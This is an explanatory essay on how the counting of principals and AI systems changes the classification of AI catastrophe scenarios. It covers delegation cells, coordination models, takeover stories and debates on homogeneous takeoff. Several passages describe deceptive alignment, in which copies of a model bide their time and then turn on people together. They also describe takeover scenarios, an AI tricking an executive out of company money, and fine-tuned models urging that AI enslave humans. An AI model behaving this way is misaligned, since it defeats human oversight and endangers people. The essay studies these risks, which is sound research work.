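# Reclassifying AI catastrophe scenarios under different ways of counting people and AI systems

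## The four-cell classification and its missing counting rule

In AI safety research, *delegation* means that people hand a task to one or more AI systems. A system's *principal* is the person, firm, state or other institution it acts for. Some researchers sort the risks of delegation by whether there is one principal or many, and whether there is one AI system or many. This matters in practice because a fault in one system calls for different work from a clash between systems that each do what their principals want.

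Counting principals and AI systems is difficult, and the count can change which category an AI catastrophe scenario falls into. A bank may run a thousand copies of one model at once. Each copy, or *instance*, has its own context and task, but all of them run on the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A reader could count this as one AI system or a thousand, and could count the bank as one principal or as several departments that want different things.

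### Delegation and the four cells

The classification comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Andrew Critch had started using the labels in a course at Berkeley in 2018, because students kept mixing up which kind of case they were discussing, as Critch recalled in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). The number of principals always comes first:

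- *Single/single*: one principal, one AI system. A novelist asks an assistant to check a manuscript for contradictions.
- *Single/multi*: one principal, several AI systems. A delivery company runs a fleet of drones.
- *Multi/single*: several principals, one AI system. The owners of the flats in a building share a system that plans repairs.
- *Multi/multi*: several principals, several AI systems. The buyer and the seller of a used car each send an AI agent to haggle.

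For every act of delegation, Critch and Krueger ask whether the humans can understand the system, instruct it, and stop it if understanding and instruction fail. The difficulties vary by cell. Their analogy for single/single is a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass if he becomes erratic. If many machines replace Bob, Alice also has to watch how they interact, since poor coordination among them can waste energy or cause pollution. If a committee replaces Alice, a member who suspects that the system should be shut down may need to say so where the system cannot listen. And when Alice wants to check a system that belongs to somebody else, the owner's privacy is an obstacle.

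Critch later added two labels, zero/single and zero/multi, in a table of research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). They cover work that involves no particular human principal, such as research on how one system handles unfamiliar data or how several learning agents behave together.

### Why single/single cases tend to multiply

Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger agree that this case is hard, but they doubt that the world would stay in it for long. Outsiders will want to own or share control of a powerful system, and its builders may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. Either development would increase the number of principals. The number of systems would also grow, because the builders can make money by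 selling copies and rival groups who see what the system can do have reason to build their own.

Their conclusion, which they call the *multiplicity thesis*, is that soon after one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will probably have incentives to share control of the system or reproduce its abilities. This is weaker than predicting that every such system will spread, because it is only a claim about incentives.

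The thesis is awkward for safety research. If researchers learn to make one system reliably serve one principal, and companies then sell several such systems to different customers, a multi/multi world results at once, and the designers have not allowed for how the systems will interact. Critch and Krueger cite a small-scale precedent, the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of competing firms' trading algorithms. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that success in the laboratory shortens the time left to prepare for many systems at once, because a company can sell a system that reliably does what its user wants.

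Critch and Krueger themselves describe an optimistic view in reply, that people would coordinate through ordinary politics, as they did in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Other people take the multiplicity thesis as a reason to make the first powerful system so dominant that nobody can build a second. Critch accepts the logic of that plan but thinks it is politically and socially crazy, because any group that announced the plan would alienate everyone whose help it needed.

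The multiplicity thesis also depends on an unstated choice about how to count. When a builder sells a copy, Critch and Krueger treat the copy as another AI system. This makes sense if every running copy counts as a system. If copies with the same weights count as one system, a sale adds only a customer, so the single/single case becomes multi/single. It would then become multi/multi only through imitation, when a rival trains its own model. Similarly, a quarrel among the builders turns one principal into several only if their company counted as one principal at first.

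### What the definitions leave open

Critch and Krueger let an institution count as one principal if it is united and organised enough that, for the AI system's purposes, "the institution can be modeled as a single human". They say it is an open research question when an institution meets that condition. They also write that "both views may be useful" when a collection of interacting systems could be seen as several systems or as one composite system. For their chapter on single/multi delegation, they use a rough working test called operational separation, which counts units separately if each is tightly connected internally and only loosely connected to the others.

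Their general definition of "AI system" does not settle how to count systems, since it covers any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A fleet of delivery drones is therefore one AI system by the general definition and many by the working test. Critch and Krueger use both counts in a single example, a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth unfit for human life. A war requires at least two systems, but when opposing teams built them, Critch and Krueger classify the disaster by treating the fighting machines together as one "aggregate AI system" that humanity cannot survive.

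This is deliberate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compared an AI system to a strawberry, which you can count, and AI technology to strawberry jam, which you can only have more or less of. But you can also regard all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system with many builders. Critch said that switching between these frames takes effort and that each gives a different view. Switching is good advice for thinking about one case, but someone comparing two catastrophe stories needs to hold the frame fixed, or the comparison will pick up differences that come only from the counting.

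### Counting rules as equivalence relations

Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that one can count the same object as one deck or as fifty-two cards, so we must say what kind of thing we are counting before we can ask how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* traces the idea from there. Carrara (2009), in *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts*, states the general thesis that a number is always relative to a concept that specifies what counts as a unit. Naming a kind may still not be enough. David Wiggins observed that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so nobody can say definitely how many crowns the Pope is wearing. Wiggins lists "machine" among the words with the same problem.

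A *counting rule* supplies the missing unit. Formally it is an equivalence relation, written ~, on the set of things to be counted, which are people on one side and running processes on the other. For people, x ~ y means that x and y belong to the same principal; for processes, that they belong to the same AI system. An equivalence relation meets three conditions:

- x ~ x, for every x;
- if x ~ y, then y ~ x;
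- if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

Any such relation divides the set into non-overlapping groups, called equivalence classes, and each class counts as one unit. Let H be the set of people for whom the systems act and P the set of processes. Each set has its own rule. The number of principals is then the number of classes in H, written |H/~|, and the number of AI systems is |P/~|. A side is "single" if its number is 1 and "multi" if its number is 2 or more. Critch's zero labels correspond to an empty H, which has no classes under any rule.

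One rule is *coarser* than another if it groups together everything the other does, and possibly more. Each class under the coarser rule is then a union of whole classes under the finer one, so the coarser rule cannot give a higher count. Moving to a coarser rule can therefore turn "multi" into "single" but never the reverse. Under the finest rule every process is a separate system, and under the coarsest all processes form one system. Anyone free to pick the rule can thus call any two or more processes either one system or many, so a label means little until its author has defended the rule behind it.

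Some pairs of rules, such as "same family" and "same firm", can't be ranked as finer and coarser. A *model family* is all the models that descend from one pretraining run, including fine-tuned versions. Two processes can share a family but work for different firms, since two firms can license the same family, and they can work for the same firm but belong to different families, since one firm can run several. Switching between the two rules can therefore raise or lower the count.

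The condition about x, y and z rules out some tempting candidates. "Has an employer in common with" fails as a counting rule for people if some of them hold two jobs. Ann and Bea may share one employer and Bea and Carl another, while Ann and Carl share none. Resemblance has the same flaw, because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one. Critch and Krueger's tests both involve degrees ("sufficiently" aligned, "relatively" well connected), so each needs a cut-off and a way of handling chains before we can use it to count.

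### A worked example

Suppose two developers, North and South, license three model families. North trained Ash and Birch, and South trained Cedar. Five client firms run 1,000 instances between them.

| Client firm | Ash (North) | Birch (North) | Cedar (South) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Firm 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Firm 3 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Firm 4 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
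| Firm 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |

If every instance counts separately, there are 1,000 AI systems. Counting by client firm gives five, counting by family gives three, and counting by developer gives two. A stricter rule groups two instances together only if they share both a firm and a family. This gives six, because firm 1 runs two families.

If each client firm counts as one principal, the whole market is multi/multi under all of these rules. The choice of rule matters only when a story concerns part of the market. The table gives the cell for each case, with the number of AI systems in brackets.

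| Case | By instance | By family | By client firm | By developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | multi/multi (1,000) | multi/multi (3) | multi/multi (5) | multi/multi (2) |
| Firm 1 | single/multi (400) | single/multi (2) | single/single (1) | single/multi (2) |
| Firm 2 | single/multi (200) | single/single (1) | single/single (1) | single/single (1) |
| Firms 3 and 4 | multi/multi (300) | multi/single (1) | multi/multi (2) | multi/single (1) |

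Firm 1 has one system by the firm rule and two by the family rule. Firms 3 and 4 together have two systems by the firm rule but only one by the family rule.

The number of human principals can also change. If one holding company owns all five firms and directs them closely, five principals become one, and the market goes from multi/multi to single/multi under every rule in the table except the firm rule. Under the firm rule, the result depends on whether "firm" means the subsidiary or its owner. If it means the owner, the market is single/single. If the developers count as principals alongside their clients, there are seven principals.

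Two counting rules can give the same number of systems but group the instances differently. The developer rule gives two systems, one of 800 instances and one of 200. Another rule groups instances whenever a chain of shared firms or shared families links them. Because Firm 1 links Ash to Cedar, this rule also gives two systems, but they have 700 and 300 instances. Working out which instances would fail together therefore requires the grouping as well as the count.

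Agents assembled from several models complicate the count further. Suppose firm 1 pairs each of its 100 Cedar instances with an Ash instance, so that Ash makes a plan and Cedar checks it. If each pair is one agent, the market holds 900 agents, 100 of which contain two families. "Shares a family with" is then no longer an equivalence relation, because a paired agent shares Ash with an agent at firm 2 and Cedar with an agent at firm 5, but those two agents share no family. Sorting agents by the exact set of families inside them restores separate groups and gives four systems (Ash, Ash with Cedar, Birch, Cedar). Sorting by the family that makes the plan gives three. Merging all agents connected by a chain of shared families gives two. The phrase "same model family" fits all three methods equally well, so whoever applies the rule has to choose.

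### Seven takeover stories

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, by Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin (2021), provides a set of scenarios on which to try such rules. It compares seven scenarios in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. The researcher Paul Christiano had described three of them, Critch two and Daniel Kokotajlo one; the seventh is the classic scenario that most readers remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper distinguishes the scenarios by the speed of AI progress, the goals that the systems pursue, and whether one AI system takes over (*unipolar*) or several do (*multipolar*).

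| Scenario | In brief | Speed | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent | Fast | Unipolar |
| Flash economy | Several systems divide industry between them | Fast | Multipolar |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Many systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want | Slow | Multipolar |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Many systems make the world look good to human judges | Slow | Multipolar |
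| Production web | Many systems maximise output | Slow | Multipolar |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Many systems seek influence and seize it in a crisis | Slow | Multipolar |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | One system pulls ahead of many others | Slow | Unipolar |

Polarity is similar to the AI half of the four cells, but it describes only who ends up in control. Kokotajlo's story begins with many AI systems working across the economy and ends with one in command, so Clarke and Martin call it unipolar, although a count at the start would give many. Polarity also leaves out the principals. Clarke and Martin did not assign any of the seven stories to a cell, and doing so requires counting the principals and choosing a rule for counting the AI systems.

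Clarke and Martin listed the similarity of the systems, in learning algorithm, fine-tuning data and alignment, as a variable worth knowing. They noted that it has important consequences for whether the systems cooperate or fight, but set it aside. A recount has to include it, because a rule based on weights or families counts systems by common origin, which is a main source of similarity. Their remarks on part 2 of *What failure looks like* suggest that similarity may matter a great deal, because AIs that happen to learn similar objectives can pool their resources and take control even though each is less capable on its own.

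Clarke and Martin also reported how much weight researchers gave to some of these scenarios. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents gave on average 16 per cent to a superintelligence scenario of the brain-in-a-box kind, 18 per cent to part 1 of *What failure looks like*, 16 per cent to part 2, 26 per cent to war and misuse, and 25 per cent to other scenarios. These shares do not measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

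The scenarios also overlapped, and the organisers advised readers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to take the results "with a grain of salt". The figures record opinion in 2020; *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a later attempt to measure how convincing experts find various threat models. Sorted by Clarke and Martin's labels, the 2020 answers put 16 per cent on a single AI system and 34 per cent on many. That split holds only if the many systems in Christiano's two stories count separately. To the extent that respondents were picturing copies of one model, a rule that counts systems by their weights would move their share of the 34 per cent to the single system.

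## The case for counting every running copy

Under the *instance rule*, the bank that runs a thousand copies of one model has a thousand AI systems. Each copy talks to a different customer, acts on the text of that conversation, and usually has no access to the other 999. The argument for the rule is that this separation determines what each copy can respond to and whether the copies can work together.

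### Where one copy ends

Critch and Krueger's working test, operational separation, supports counting every running copy. It compares the bandwidth among a unit's own sensors, processors and actuators with the bandwidth between units, which may be physically or only virtually separate.

The word "virtually" matters because conversations with a language model do not correspond one-to-one with machines. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that one chip can process several conversations at once, and that a provider may send successive messages of one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California. If we counted machines, we would count unrelated conversations on the same chip as one, and a single conversation spread across servers as several.

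Within a conversation, each step of the model's processing is very densely linked to earlier ones. When the model Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes the next, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from the earlier positions, by Beckmann and Butlin's count. Each channel carries 128 numbers, so one prediction draws on about 8.2 million numbers. Another copy can normally contribute only by sending text, one token at a time. Because bandwidth drops steeply at the edge of the conversation, the boundary falls there under this test.

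Critch and Krueger warn against treating the whole group as one agent. Doing so hides the problems of how much freedom to give each unit and how to divide the work. It also hides the danger that separate systems might cooperate unexpectedly well and bargain collectively with states or large companies. They expect the systems to remain separate because physical limits on communication between processors will force large computer systems to split up at some scale.

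### Two copies with one goal

To make the coordination problem exact, Critch and Krueger recommend the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team whose members want the same thing but see different things. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, list its parts:

- a set of agents;
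- a set of states the world can be in, with the probability of starting in each;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and everybody's actions;
- a set of observations for each agent;
- the probability of each combination of observations, given the state and the actions;
- one reward, R(s, a), which depends on the state s and the joint action a and goes to all agents alike;
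- a number of rounds, T.

Each agent has a *policy*, a table that assigns an action to each history of its own observations. Solving the problem means choosing the policies that maximise the expected total reward, E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]. No agent sees what the others observe or do.

The usual test case has two agents in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and an escape route behind the other. Here, the agents are two copies of one model. A copy that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, and the copies' errors are independent. The team gets 20 points if both open the escape door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. Suppose each copy follows the same policy of listening once and opening the door where it did not hear the tiger.

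| What the copies hear | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear correctly | 0.7225 | 20 |
| Both hear wrongly | 0.0225 | −50 |
| One hears correctly, one wrongly | 0.2550 | −100 |

Ignoring the small penalty for listening, the expected reward is 14.45 − 1.125 − 25.5, or about −12.2. If the copies listened through one shared microphone, they would always choose the same door, and the expected reward would be 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. The weights, policy and goal are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the copies receive the same information.

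More listening has limited benefit. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a policy in which both agents listen twice, open the more promising door and choose at random if the two growls disagree. Each agent is then right with probability 0.7225 + 0.255/2 = 0.85, the same as after one growl. A more careful policy opens a door only after two growls from the same side. The copies then open opposite doors in about 3 per cent of cases, but in 38 per cent one copy opens a door while the other is still listening. Even if that door is the right one, the team gets 9 points instead of 20.

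The model assumes its conclusion, since the modeller chooses the number of agents, but it does show how much a wrong number distorts the expected result. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed the best possible results for a ten-round tiger problem. Two agents can expect 60.5 points if they share all their observations, but only 15.2 if they share none. Someone who models two separate copies as one agent will therefore expect about four times the score the copies can achieve.

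Copies can also fail to coordinate when they have the same information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, imagine two identical self-driving taxis, with one group of passengers going home and another going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both make the same trip. If both must follow the same policy and nothing tells them apart, the best they can do is toss a coin each, which yields 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing only its own policy. To do better, somebody has to assign them different roles, and counting the pair as one agent hides this division of work. Emmons and colleagues expect such symmetry to be common when AI systems share source code or learned parameters.

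Planning for such a team is also harder in a formal sense. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the difficulty jumps when a second agent is added. Exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case, while for two or more they probably take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. In their hard cases, each agent sees one square of a huge grid and must name a tile for it, and a perfect score requires both agents to follow exactly the same tiling, so giving the agents identical policies doesn't remove the difficulty. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) showed in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that free communication does. If agents can share everything without penalty, planning for the team belongs to the same complexity class as planning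 for one agent.

### Preferences that refer to their holder

So far the copies have had the same goal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that even identical systems can come into conflict if their preferences are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, two copies of a letting assistant can both have the preference "my user should get the flat" and still compete if they serve different applicants. In the decision model, this preference gives each copy a different reward function, so the problem is no longer a team problem. Shah compared this with people, who are built very much alike and still fail to strike bargains.

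Evan Hubinger expects copies to coordinate easily because they are so similar, but he agreed that AI systems will have indexical preferences to the extent that they are aligned with users who have them. So when users' interests diverge, their copies' aims diverge too, and more so the better each copy serves its own user.

Indexical preferences support a count of one thousand only if the principal gives each copy its own task or user. If the bank tells all thousand copies to reduce fraud across the whole bank, "my user" refers to the same bank every time, and the copies have no conflict of this kind. If it scores each copy on its own caseload, two copies may compete for the same human investigator's time. When the copies share a task and a user, the case for counting them separately rests on their having separate information.

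### Where a mind begins and ends

Philosophers have asked a similar question about which of a language model's processes belong to the same mind, if the model has anything like beliefs and intentions. Beckmann and Butlin take three answers seriously and do not choose between them. Two of them depend on *personas*, stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant, each with its own values and traits.

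| View | What counts as one mind | Minds in 1,000 conversations, all with the assistant persona | Minds if one conversation drifts into a second persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one persona is active | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona, wherever they are active | 1 | 2 |

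The main argument for counting each conversation as a separate individual is that the model's internal states persist within it. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them later. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the line began and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as something close to an intention. Other conversations running on the same weights have no access to that representation.

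Their small experiment shows how much depends on this stored state. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona that claims to be conscious. They then altered the stored numbers for the model's earlier replies, leaving the text and the model's weights unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original numbers and a "language model" in all ten with the altered ones.

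Simultaneous instances can also hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose one user credibly tells an instance about an event that happened after the model's training ended, and another user tells a second instance something incompatible. If the two instances are one mind, that mind believes both a claim and its denial. Beckmann and Butlin discuss this objection to the model-persona view and think it is less serious than it looks. They suggest that one mind might have many branches with different experiences, and that beliefs could therefore differ between branches, as a person's beliefs differ from one year to the next.

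That reply may successfully defend the model-persona view as an account of minds, but it is less helpful for counting AI systems to predict their behavior. A person never acts on their beliefs at 20 and their beliefs at 40 at the same time, but two branches with different beliefs can act at once, and one may sell what the other is buying. To predict what either will do, an observer has to know what that branch has read, and so still has to track instances.

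### How much sharing merges two copies

Critch and Krueger give no figure for how low the bandwidth between two units has to be. Al-Husseini and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which teams can pool their information only at some moments, for example because jamming cuts off radio contact in certain places. Each task below has its own conditions for sharing. The last column shows how much of the gap between never sharing and always sharing is closed by occasional sharing.

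| Task and number of rounds | Never share | Sometimes share | Always share | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 | 43% |
| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing, 4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100% |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

In box pushing, occasional contact works as well as complete sharing, so treating the pair as one agent does no harm. In the tiger problem, treating them as one agent is badly misleading. In firefighting, even complete sharing improves the result very little, and the count hardly matters. No single bandwidth threshold could separate these cases. A defender of the instance rule can instead merge two copies only when a model of them as one agent predicts their behaviour well enough for the purpose at hand. The drawback is that the same two copies may be one system for one task and two for another.

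Merging copies that are in fast contact is also difficult when some are connected only through another copy. A coordinating copy might constantly exchange messages with 100 workers that never contact each other. If fast contact merges copies, each worker belongs with the coordinator but not with the other workers, which breaks the rule that groups must not overlap. Merging them all gives one system of 101 copies, even though two workers may have incompatible information. Counting them separately gives 101 systems and ignores how closely the coordinator directs the workers.

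Shared memory is a form of communication, so it merges two copies for a given decision only if everything relevant reaches both in time. If both copies in the tiger problem wrote what they heard in a common log and read it before acting, they would notice any disagreement and could listen again. If the log arrived a round late, they could still open different doors. Similarly, a thousand copies that can all search the same customer database remain separate with respect to anything they have not yet written down or looked up.

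A copied conversation is harder to count. A provider can continue one transcript on two servers, where the same weights rebuild almost the same internal state, so the two copies at first differ in little but location. The instance rule still counts two, because the next message may reach only one of them. When a conversation moves from one server to another, Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a new instance begins or the old one is reconstructed and continues. The instance rule must treat it as the old one continuing, because otherwise the number of AI systems would rise each time a provider rerouted its traffic.

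### Counting over time

The count does rise and fall by the minute. The bank might run 1,000 copies at noon and 40 at midnight. If each of the 1,000 handles 20 conversations a day, one after another, the bank has used 20,000 instances that day but never more than 1,000 at once. A conversation that waits overnight for a customer's reply uses no computation during the wait, so someone has to decide whether it still counts as a running copy.

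These swings affect the count more than which of the four cells a scenario falls into. But a firm that runs two copies by day and one by night would still alternate between single/multi and single/single, even though nobody changed the model or its purpose. A classification that uses the instance rule therefore has to state the moment or period it covers.

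## The case for counting shared weights and model families

Under the *weights rule*, two instances belong to the same system if they run on exactly the same weights. This gives a steadier number than counting copies. The bank has one AI system both at noon, when it runs 1,000 copies of its model, and at midnight, when it runs 40. The *family rule* is coarser because it also groups a model with its fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

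Both rules rest on the idea that training largely determines how a model behaves. The bank's copies all share the same training, so any fault it left in the model is in every copy.

### How a shared fault changes the risk

The market in the earlier worked example had 1,000 instances: 500 of Ash, 300 of Birch and 200 of Cedar. Suppose each AI system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden fault, independently of the others. The expected number of faulty instances is then 100 however we group the instances into systems, but the chance of a very bad outcome depends on which instances share faults.

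| Where faults arise | Expected faulty instances | Standard deviation | Chance that at least half are faulty | Chance that all are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each instance | 100 | 9.5 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Separately in each of three families | 100 | 185 | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Once, for all 1,000 instances | 100 | 300 | 10% | 10% |

Someone who assumes that a thousand systems are independent will plan for roughly 100 of them to be faulty. If they all share one set of weights, there is instead a 90% chance that none are faulty and a 10% chance that all are. Dividing the market among three families makes total failure a hundred times less likely, but it does not reduce the chance that at least half the market is faulty, because the Ash family alone makes up half the market.

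The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* (2025) gives two reasons to expect related models to share faults. Problems such as scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims of its own, are more closely correlated between models with a common training history. Such models might also end up with similar unwanted goals. Separate families could share faults too if their developers copied one another's methods, in which case the 0.1 per cent in the table would be too low.

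### Hubinger's argument for similarity

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the first very advanced AI systems would probably be much alike. He called this a *homogeneous takeoff*, with "takeoff" meaning the period in which powerful AI arrives and transforms the world. Most discussion at the time was about how fast and how smoothly this would happen. Hubinger thought similarity mattered more and was a separate question, because many organisations could slowly deploy near-identical systems, or a single organisation could build many different ones.

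Hubinger expected that training an advanced system would take far more computing power than running it, so any organisation able to train one could also run many copies. Because training a new system for each use would be wasteful, he expected developers to mostly fine-tune a model they already had, even in an economy of specialised AI services. For the same reason, he expected most other organisations to buy or license the first system.

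Some would still want their own AI, such as a government that did not trust a rival state's. Hubinger expected them to copy a design that had already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. In a later interview he imagined a country spending one per cent of its GDP on a system after a rival had succeeded with transformers, the design behind today's language models. That country would be unlikely to risk the money on a different design. It could also learn the rival's general method from one departing employee, although weights are easier to keep secret.

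Hubinger thought the similarity would last as AI improved. If the first system is competent at alignment research and helps to build its successor, the successor should have similar alignment properties, especially if developers make it by fine-tuning the first. Smaller and more reckless developers would eventually be able to build an equivalent of the first system, but by then the leading systems would be far ahead.

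Hubinger did not choose a counting rule, and his reasons support different ones. Copying and licensing produce instances with the same weights, and fine-tuning produces members of the same family. But a rival that imitates the first developer does its own pretraining and so starts a new family. Counting the rival's model as the same system would require a rule based on similar training methods, which would not sort systems into clear groups. His point about imitation is therefore better evidence that separate systems will share faults than that they are one system.

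### What would follow

Hubinger drew four consequences. An *aligned* system here is one that tries to do what its principal wants. If advanced systems are alike in this respect, aligned and misaligned ones are unlikely to exist side by side. That makes a catastrophe in which people with aligned AI systems lose to a coalition of misaligned ones improbable.

He also expected similar systems to coordinate easily, which would make disasters from failed coordination or failed bargaining less likely. He thought some conflict would remain, since different groups of people, each with aligned AI, would still have to bargain with one another. But he thought most of the danger came from bargaining between aligned and misaligned systems, which would not occur in his scenario.

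The most disputed consequence concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. Hubinger thought there would probably be no warning of this. If the developers missed the deception in the first system, all its copies could wait and then turn on people at the same moment, when it was too late to recover.

Rohin Shah replied that warnings could come in several ways. An early system might do something so clumsy and harmful that people would see what a more capable version would do. A deceptive system might try a plan and get caught, or might gamble on a poor plan because its developer was about to replace it. A person or another AI might also demonstrate the deception. Shah thought that similarity among AI systems made only a demonstration by another AI less likely. Hubinger answered that it also made two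 of the other warnings less likely, because a joint plan is harder to bungle and because a system loses little by being replaced if its successor will have the same goals. Shah counted a discovery in the laboratory as a warning, whereas Hubinger required a deployed model to cause obvious harm.

Shah suspected that the argument needed the copies, as a group, to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to seize control. Another participant disagreed and compared the copies to a ship's crew. Discontent can grow gradually until the crew is strong enough to mutiny, and the captain may see no sign of it because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they can win. Shah accepted that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed for this reason, but he still expected smaller deceptions first, such as an AI system tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's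 money.

Finally, Hubinger concluded that the alignment of the first advanced system would be critical even if AI progressed slowly. If later systems are copies or descendants of the first, they will have the same mistakes, even though people often assume that slow progress leaves time to correct them. Shah pointed out that if people do learn from the faults of early systems and fix them, the later systems will not be like the first. Hubinger doubted that people would do this, because organisations often copy a method even after it has turned out to have safety problems.

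### Alike in what respect?

Shah mainly objected to calling AI systems homogeneous without saying in what respect. He expected them to have similar learning algorithms but very different fine-tuning data. He argued that Hubinger's points about cost and imitation support the claim that algorithms will be similar, but that Hubinger then assumed similar algorithms would lead to similar alignment. Shah thought alignment would depend a good deal on fine-tuning, and developers were already fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 for many different tasks. He did expect most systems to end up similarly aligned, but his reason was that people would work to make each of them safe.

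Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. He argued that once a model is general enough to do every task its users need, fine-tuning only shows it which task to do. By then the model is either trying to do what users ask or pursuing some other objective, and a little more training will not change that. When Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, Hubinger clarified that he meant later models that would pursue an objective fairly coherently, though he said he was quite uncertain about this. Shah doubted that training would produce such models, which was largely why they disagreed about fine-tuning.

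Later evidence supports Shah's narrower point that fine-tuning can change alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, abstract quoted in Willison 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user. On prompts unrelated to programming, the resulting models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

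The family rule counts the original GPT-4o and the version trained on insecure code as the same system, even though the second is far more dangerous. The weights rule separates them, but it also separates versions that hardly differ. If a provider made a tiny adjustment to its model every week, it would have 52 AI systems by the end of the year under the weights rule, but one under the family rule. Neither rule tracks alignment, because a change to the weights can be important or trivial.

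### About ten minds

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, counted AI systems this way in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025. He expects AI development to become very concentrated unless governments coordinate to prevent it, because huge training runs and data centres bring large returns to scale. One to five companies might each have one to three top models, with a million copies of each model running. He said that if the models were superintelligent, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

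Ten is a rough figure, since these ranges allow 1 to 15 models. Counting instances would give 1 million to 15 million AI systems. Kokotajlo prefers the smaller count because he is interested in whose values would direct the armies of robots and the information that people receive. If a million copies share the same values, their number doesn't affect the answer to that question.

The number of people who decide those minds' values is a separate matter. Kokotajlo said that nobody currently gets to decide what values the models have, because nobody knows how to specify them reliably. If researchers solved that problem, the decision might fall to the companies' chief executives, or to somewhere between one and a hundred people. Kokotajlo would prefer a democratic process in which everybody votes on the models' values. He thinks this is more realistic than trying to spread AI development across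 millions of small, separately owned clusters of computer chips. Ten minds could therefore serve either a handful of people or the whole population, depending on who chose their values.

### Seven senses of "the same AI"

Shared weights are only one thing people mean when they call two AIs the same. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* frames the question as whether two actions, which can be as small as a single token, come from the same AI.

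One of its examples is a game in which a single model plays three characters, red, blue and green, in a shared transcript. Each character has its own objective, and training adjusts how each character's moves are chosen based on that character's score. The table applies each sense to a move by red and a move by green.

| Sense | Two actions come from the same AI if | Red and green |
|---|---|---|
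| Pretraining run | their models descend from one pretraining run | Same |
| Exact weights | one set of weights produced both | Same |
| Context | the model had the same text in front of it | Same |
| Activations | both draw on the same internal results of processing that text | Same |
| Memory | both had access to one store of notes | The game has no such store |
| Reward | training rewarded both with the same score | Different |
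| Role in training | training gave both the same kind of incentive | Depends on how alike the objectives are |

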